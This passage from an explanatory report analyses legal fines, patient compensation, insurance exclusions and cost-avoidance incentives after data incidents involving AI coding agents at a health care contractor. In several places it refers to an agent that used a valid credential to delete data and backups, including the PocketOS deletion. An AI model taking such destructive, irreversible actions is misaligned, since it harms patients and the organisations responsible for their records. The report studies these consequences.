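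None of this money automatically goes to patients. In 2009, Congress told HHS to create a way to share penalties with the people harmed, but HHS had not done so when it asked for public comments on the idea in 2022.

### Fines and compensation under the GDPR

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. Organizations that violate the duties of controllers and processors, including those on security, contracts and breach reports, can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violating the basic principles or the rules on health data, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher.

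A poorly protected credential could fall under either ceiling, because Article 32 requires security measures and Article 5 makes security a basic principle. For a contractor with a turnover of €5 million, 2% is €100,000, so the lower ceiling would be the fixed €10 million. A regulator would be very unlikely to impose that much, because fines must be proportionate. Member states can also exempt public bodies from fines, so a public hospital in one country might pay nothing for a failure that would bring a private hospital a large fine.

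Patients have a much better route to compensation under the GDPR than under HIPAA. Article 82 lets them claim for financial and other harm, and the EU Court of Justice held in case C-340/21 that fear of future misuse of personal data can count as harm. If the hospital and the contractor are both responsible for the same damage, a patient can claim the full amount from either one, and whoever pays can then recover the other's share. If the contractor goes bankrupt, patients can still claim the full amount from the hospital, but the hospital may be unable to recover the contractor's share.

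Contracts between companies cannot reduce these claims. The EU's new product liability rules likewise prevent a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

### What regulators have collected

Penalties can be far below the legal maximum. MMG Fusion, a US software company that handled patient data for health care providers, suffered an intrusion in December 2020, and the data of 15 million people ended up on the dark web. OCR found that the company had not carried out a proper risk analysis. The company settled for $10,000 because OCR took its financial condition into account, according to Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR’s continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026). MMG Fusion must also follow a corrective plan under three years of monitoring.

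Australian Clinical Labs paid far more for a breach that affected far fewer people. It agreed to a A$5.8 million penalty over a 2022 cyber incident that compromised the data of about 223,000 people, including health information. According to JWS, A$4.2 million was for failing to protect the data, A$800,000 for assessing the breach too slowly, and A$800,000 for telling the regulator too late. Before approving the penalty in October 2025, the Federal Court asked whether it was large enough to deter others, given the company's size and profits. The penalty was the first civil penalty under Australia's Privacy Act.

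The next table compares these two cases with Assured Imaging's settlement over a ransomware attack and Memorial Healthcare System's settlement over misuse of a former employee's login.

| Organisation | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMG Fusion | 15 million | $10,000 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| Assured Imaging | 244,813 | $375,000 | About $1.50 |
| Australian Clinical Labs | About 223,000 | A$5.8 million | About A$26 |
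| Memorial Healthcare System | 115,143 | $5.5 million | About $48 |

The number of patients affected is evidently a poor guide to the penalty. Regulators also considered what each organisation had done wrong and, at least for MMG Fusion, what it could afford. None of these cases involved an AI agent, and no regulator appears to have fined a health care organisation over a coding agent so far. The cases are still useful evidence because a missing risk analysis or a late report would be the same failure if an agent had caused the incident.

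An incident can be expensive even when the payment is small. An organisation also pays for investigators, lawyers and letters to patients, and three years of monitoring takes up a good deal of staff time. For a small contractor, losing its hospital clients could easily cost more than the penalty.

### Insurance

A contractor might have three kinds of insurance that could cover an agent's mistake. General liability insurance covers injuries, property damage and some claims over published material. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in the contractor's services, and cyber insurance covers data incidents.

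Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some of these policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The last category includes some privacy violations, so the exclusion could affect patients' claims in event B. It could also affect a claim by a patient who receives the wrong drug after an agent deletes an allergy record.

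The new exclusions change less for the lost data itself. General liability policies commonly excluded damage to electronic data long before coding agents existed, and many also exclude leaks of confidential information. A contractor that relied on such a policy for event A would probably have had no cover even without the new exclusions.

Exclusions in professional liability policies are more worrying for a software contractor. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, intended for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. If a contractor's policy has that wording, the insurer might refuse to pay for almost any mistake involving a coding agent. Insurers do not have to use these exclusions, so the contractor needs to read its own policy, especially at renewal.

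Cyber insurance is the most likely source of cover. A typical policy can pay for investigators, data recovery, letters to patients and legal defence, and sometimes for regulatory fines where the law allows it. Some policies pay only after a security failure, such as an intrusion. In event A the agent used a valid credential on a system it had permission to work on, so nobody broke in. A policy that also covers accidental system failures or staff mistakes would suit this event better. Event B fits ordinary cover more easily because it is an unauthorised disclosure of personal data.

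An insurer may also refuse to pay a customer that did not take the precautions it promised. Cottage Health, a California hospital group, settled a lawsuit for about $4.1 million after patient records became accessible on the internet. In 2015 its insurer, Columbia Casualty, sued to recover the money, alleging that the group had not maintained the security practices described in its insurance application. The court dismissed the insurer's lawsuit without deciding who was right, because the parties first had to try to resolve the dispute another way. A contractor that tells its insurer it keeps separate backups, then gives an agent a credential that can delete them, could face the same argument.

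Some specialist insurance policies now cover AI failures directly. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such policies could fill part of the gap in coverage, but a contractor would need to check whether a policy covers lost hospital records or only the poor performance of the contractor's own product.

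### Does the cost fall on the party that can prevent the harm?

Calabresi argues that the "cheapest cost avoider" should pay for harm, because a company that bears the cost will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But the cheapest cost avoider can differ from one precaution to another. The contractor can most easily keep a powerful credential out of a project folder, the tool maker can make the harness pause before a permanent deletion, and the cloud host can keep backups apart from the live data.

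Standard vendor terms weaken this incentive for tool makers. Suppose a tool maker has 10,000 customers like the contractor, and a better check on deletions would cost it $1 million a year. Across all customers, the check would prevent an average of one $2 million loss a year, so it is worth building. But if liability is capped at $12,000 per customer, the check would save the tool maker only $12,000 a year in claims, so on those figures alone it would not build the check.

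Vendors can reply that customers would pay for a safer product, and that a well-known accident costs vendors more in lost sales than in legal claims. Railway's case partly supports this. The cloud host extended its recovery period without any known court order, but only after the PocketOS deletion was widely publicized. It had not done so after another customer's earlier loss. Reputation is a weaker incentive when customers stay silent or cannot tell which company was at fault.

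Making the contractor pay has a different weakness, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose separate backups would cost a contractor $10,000 a year and cut its yearly risk of a $2 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. They would prevent an average of $30,000 in losses a year. But if the contractor has only $200,000 and no insurance, they would reduce its own expected loss by just $3,000 a year. It may decide to go without the backups, and if the loss then happened, the contractor would go bankrupt and the hospital would bear most of the cost.

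The MMG Fusion settlement shows a similar difficulty with penalties. HIPAA's rules let HHS consider an organisation's finances when setting a penalty. A penalty that closes a small company may recover little money and leave its clients without a supplier. But if other small companies expect to pay $10,000 after exposing millions of records, the penalty gives them little reason to spend more than that on security.

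Insurance can restore some of the incentive to take care if insurers charge careless customers more or require separate backups. A hospital can also check the contractor's backups and require proof of insurance before it signs. It has a strong financial reason to do so, because it will probably bear any losses that the contractor cannot pay for and the vendors are not liable for. Compulsory insurance would extend the incentive to contractors whose clients do not ask for proof of cover.
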